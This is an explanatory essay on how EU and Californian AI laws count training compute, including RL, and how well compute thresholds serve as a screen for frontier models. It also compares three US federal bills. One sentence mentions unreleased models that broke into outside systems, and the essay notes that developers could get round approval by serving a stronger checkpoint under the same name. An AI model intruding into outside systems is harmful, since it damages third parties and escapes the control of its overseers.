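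The wording still leaves developers some room in how they count. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per active parameter to read or write a token, and about six to train on one. If N is the number of active parameters, D the number of pretraining tokens and R the number of tokens in the model's RL attempts, then

C ≈ 6ND + (2 + 2 + 6)NR

The three terms in the bracket stand for writing the attempts, scoring them against a reference copy, and training on them. A hypothetical model with 200 billion active parameters, 50 trillion pretraining tokens and 25 trillion RL tokens would use 6 × 10²⁵ operations in pretraining and 5 × 10²⁵ in RL. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would make it a frontier model in California. A developer that counted only the training updates in RL would get a total of 9 × 10²⁵ and conclude that the law didn't apply. The Californian wording most naturally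 covers all the computing that RL requires, and the EU's mention of synthetic data suggests a similar reading, but a regulator would have to see the developer's arithmetic to catch the difference.

In this example, the model crosses the Californian line four fifths of the way through RL, but the law applies to the developer earlier if it planned the whole run. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has started training a model and intends to use that much compute. The harder case is a developer that plans to stop at 9 × 10²⁵, likes the results and keeps going. RL has made this more common, because a developer can extend a run for as long as the scores keep rising.

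The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies another developer's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Cursor, which built on a Moonshot model, would far exceed this threshold if the reported 85% for its own training is a share of the total including Moonshot's pretraining, because it would then have used over five times the original compute. A company that added a hazardous capability with a small amount of very effective RL would fall below the threshold, so the test is better at identifying who used a lot of compute than who added the hazard.

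### Duties that begin after pretraining

Some duties still apply to a covered model during the later stages of training. In Europe, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show they comply, is more specific about timing. Companies that sign it agree to run lighter tests at trigger points during development, which they can define by compute, training stage or who has access. They also agree to update their report on a model if further post-training undermines its conclusions, and at least every six months for their most capable models. This commitment to update reports is similar to Anthropic's old six-month rule and is the clearest provision in either jurisdiction for capability added late in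 training. Anthropic has a single compliance framework for the Code and the Californian law.

California relies more on disclosure. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report at or before the release of any new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to the National Law Review. A big RL update would presumably count as a substantial modification, but a series of small ones might not. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) also have a duty that starts before release. LegiScan's *Bill Text* describes a confidential channel through which they submit summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A law that applied only at release would have missed the incidents in which unreleased models broke into outside systems. But the developer decides how to do the assessment, and the state receives a summary.

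*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53 that Scott Singer led at the Carnegie Endowment, defends this division of work. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check the claims. The report recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The state may go beyond disclosure. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in November.

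### Does compute still work as a first screen?

Regulators chose compute thresholds because they can apply them before anyone knows what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use them to identify potentially risky models, which would then be subject to notification and closer scrutiny, such as evaluations. The results would inform the choice of safeguards. On this view, a threshold that sometimes flags a harmless model still works as intended, because flagging a model only leads to closer scrutiny.

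California's criteria for reviewing its definitions show why alternatives to a compute threshold are awkward. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, requires the state to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does fairly well on all three. Developers budget for it in advance, and chips and electricity use leave traces that outsiders can check. Nobody can run a capability test on a model that doesn't exist yet, and a developer could tune its model to score just below a capability limit. Compute also remains "a useful proxy" for capability, in Epoch AI's words, among models from roughly the same period.

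The objection that small amounts of later training can add a lot of capability is older than the current reasoning models. In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed improvements that developers could make without repeating pretraining, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor g for which

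performance(C, with the improvement) = performance(g × C, without it)

where C is the original training compute. Most of the improvements had a gain of more than 5 on the relevant benchmark, and some of more than 20. The fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training.

Suppose a model was trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and then received an improvement that had a gain of 5 and used 1% more compute. On that benchmark, it would perform like a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice California's limit. Its legal total would be only 4.04 × 10²⁵, even with post-training compute counted. The estimated gains apply to particular benchmarks and can't simply be multiplied together, and developers have since built many of the same techniques into ordinary RL. The estimates are now useful mainly as a warning that a small amount of compute used after pretraining can add a lot of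 capability.

RL now uses enough compute to affect the total that counts toward a model's legal threshold, so the broad European and Californian definitions catch more than they would have in 2023. But a developer can still get a lot of capability while staying below the thresholds. DeepSeek-V3 was the base for R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025. V3 had about 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the rule of thumb. That is a third of the EU's threshold and about 3% of California's.

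Kaplan has since said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that this figure includes post-training and RL.

If so, most of the year's Claude models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic remains covered as long as it has trained, or is training, at least one model above the threshold. It publishes system cards for its models anyway, so the immediate loss is small. A company whose models all stayed just below the threshold would have no duties under SB 53, even if those models were as capable as Anthropic's.

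backslashN calls the figure really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because a hidden project would need less compute than their designers assumed. Vladimir Nesov replies in the same discussion that "most" leaves room for the Mythos and Fable models to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guesses that they did. If he is right, California's threshold still catches the models whose hacking ability caused the most concern, and misses several less capable ones, which is roughly what a first screen should do. It may not last. Nesov also estimates that efficiency gains from 2026 let a developer reach a given capability with about a third of the compute, so a model that needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations could soon need only 10²⁶.

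The EU's lower threshold is safer in this respect, but it will cover many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to handle large numbers of models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would exclude more of the capable models that were trained efficiently. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more ordinary models and misses more dangerous ones. Kumar and Manning found that a relative threshold would be much more stable. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a median of about 14 to 16 new models a year. But it would help little against capability from RL, because it still ranks models by compute.

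David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made the same argument in November 2026, objecting that a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ operations would raise costs for smaller developers and favour well-funded ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) adds that the cutoff is about 100 times below the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. Kaplan's figure weakens that comparison, because many of the Claude models released this year must be within a factor of ten of the cutoff or below it. The concern about small developers is fairer, though the cutoff is less strict than it sounds. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 took about 10²⁴ operations, so the Allen Institute could have used nine times as much compute and stayed below it.

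Compute is probably best used as one of two triggers for notifying the regulator. A developer would give notice if it planned to exceed a compute threshold, or if any checkpoint, whatever its compute, reached a specified score on hazard tests. The EU already has part of this system, since the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk on the basis of its capabilities. The score-based trigger would catch a small model made dangerous by RL, but only if its developer ran the tests. Large developers that didn't run them would still have to give notice under the compute threshold.

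### The bills before Congress

Three proposals before the US Congress would rely less on what companies choose to disclose. None had become law by 4 December 2026, when Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in when the government would see a model.

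Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model's release. This would catch capability from RL, because the approved model would already have been through it. However, the review would come late for a developer that had to build a new safeguard, and it would not address harm from models used internally. Any approval system also needs a rule for when an updated model requires new approval. Otherwise a company could get one checkpoint approved and later serve a more capable one under the same name, a gap that already arose in the testing of Mythos Preview.

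The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also includes embedded evaluators "with employee-like access" in his principles for legislation, alongside testing and auditing, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Evaluators with such access could see hazard scores rise between RL checkpoints, weeks before there was a release candidate to approve. The draft act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

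Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect on late training would depend mostly on how the new regulator used its evaluations and its power to block a model. None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws. A developer could therefore face a federal evaluation of its finished model and still have to report to California, under SB 53, on the risks of using that model internally.
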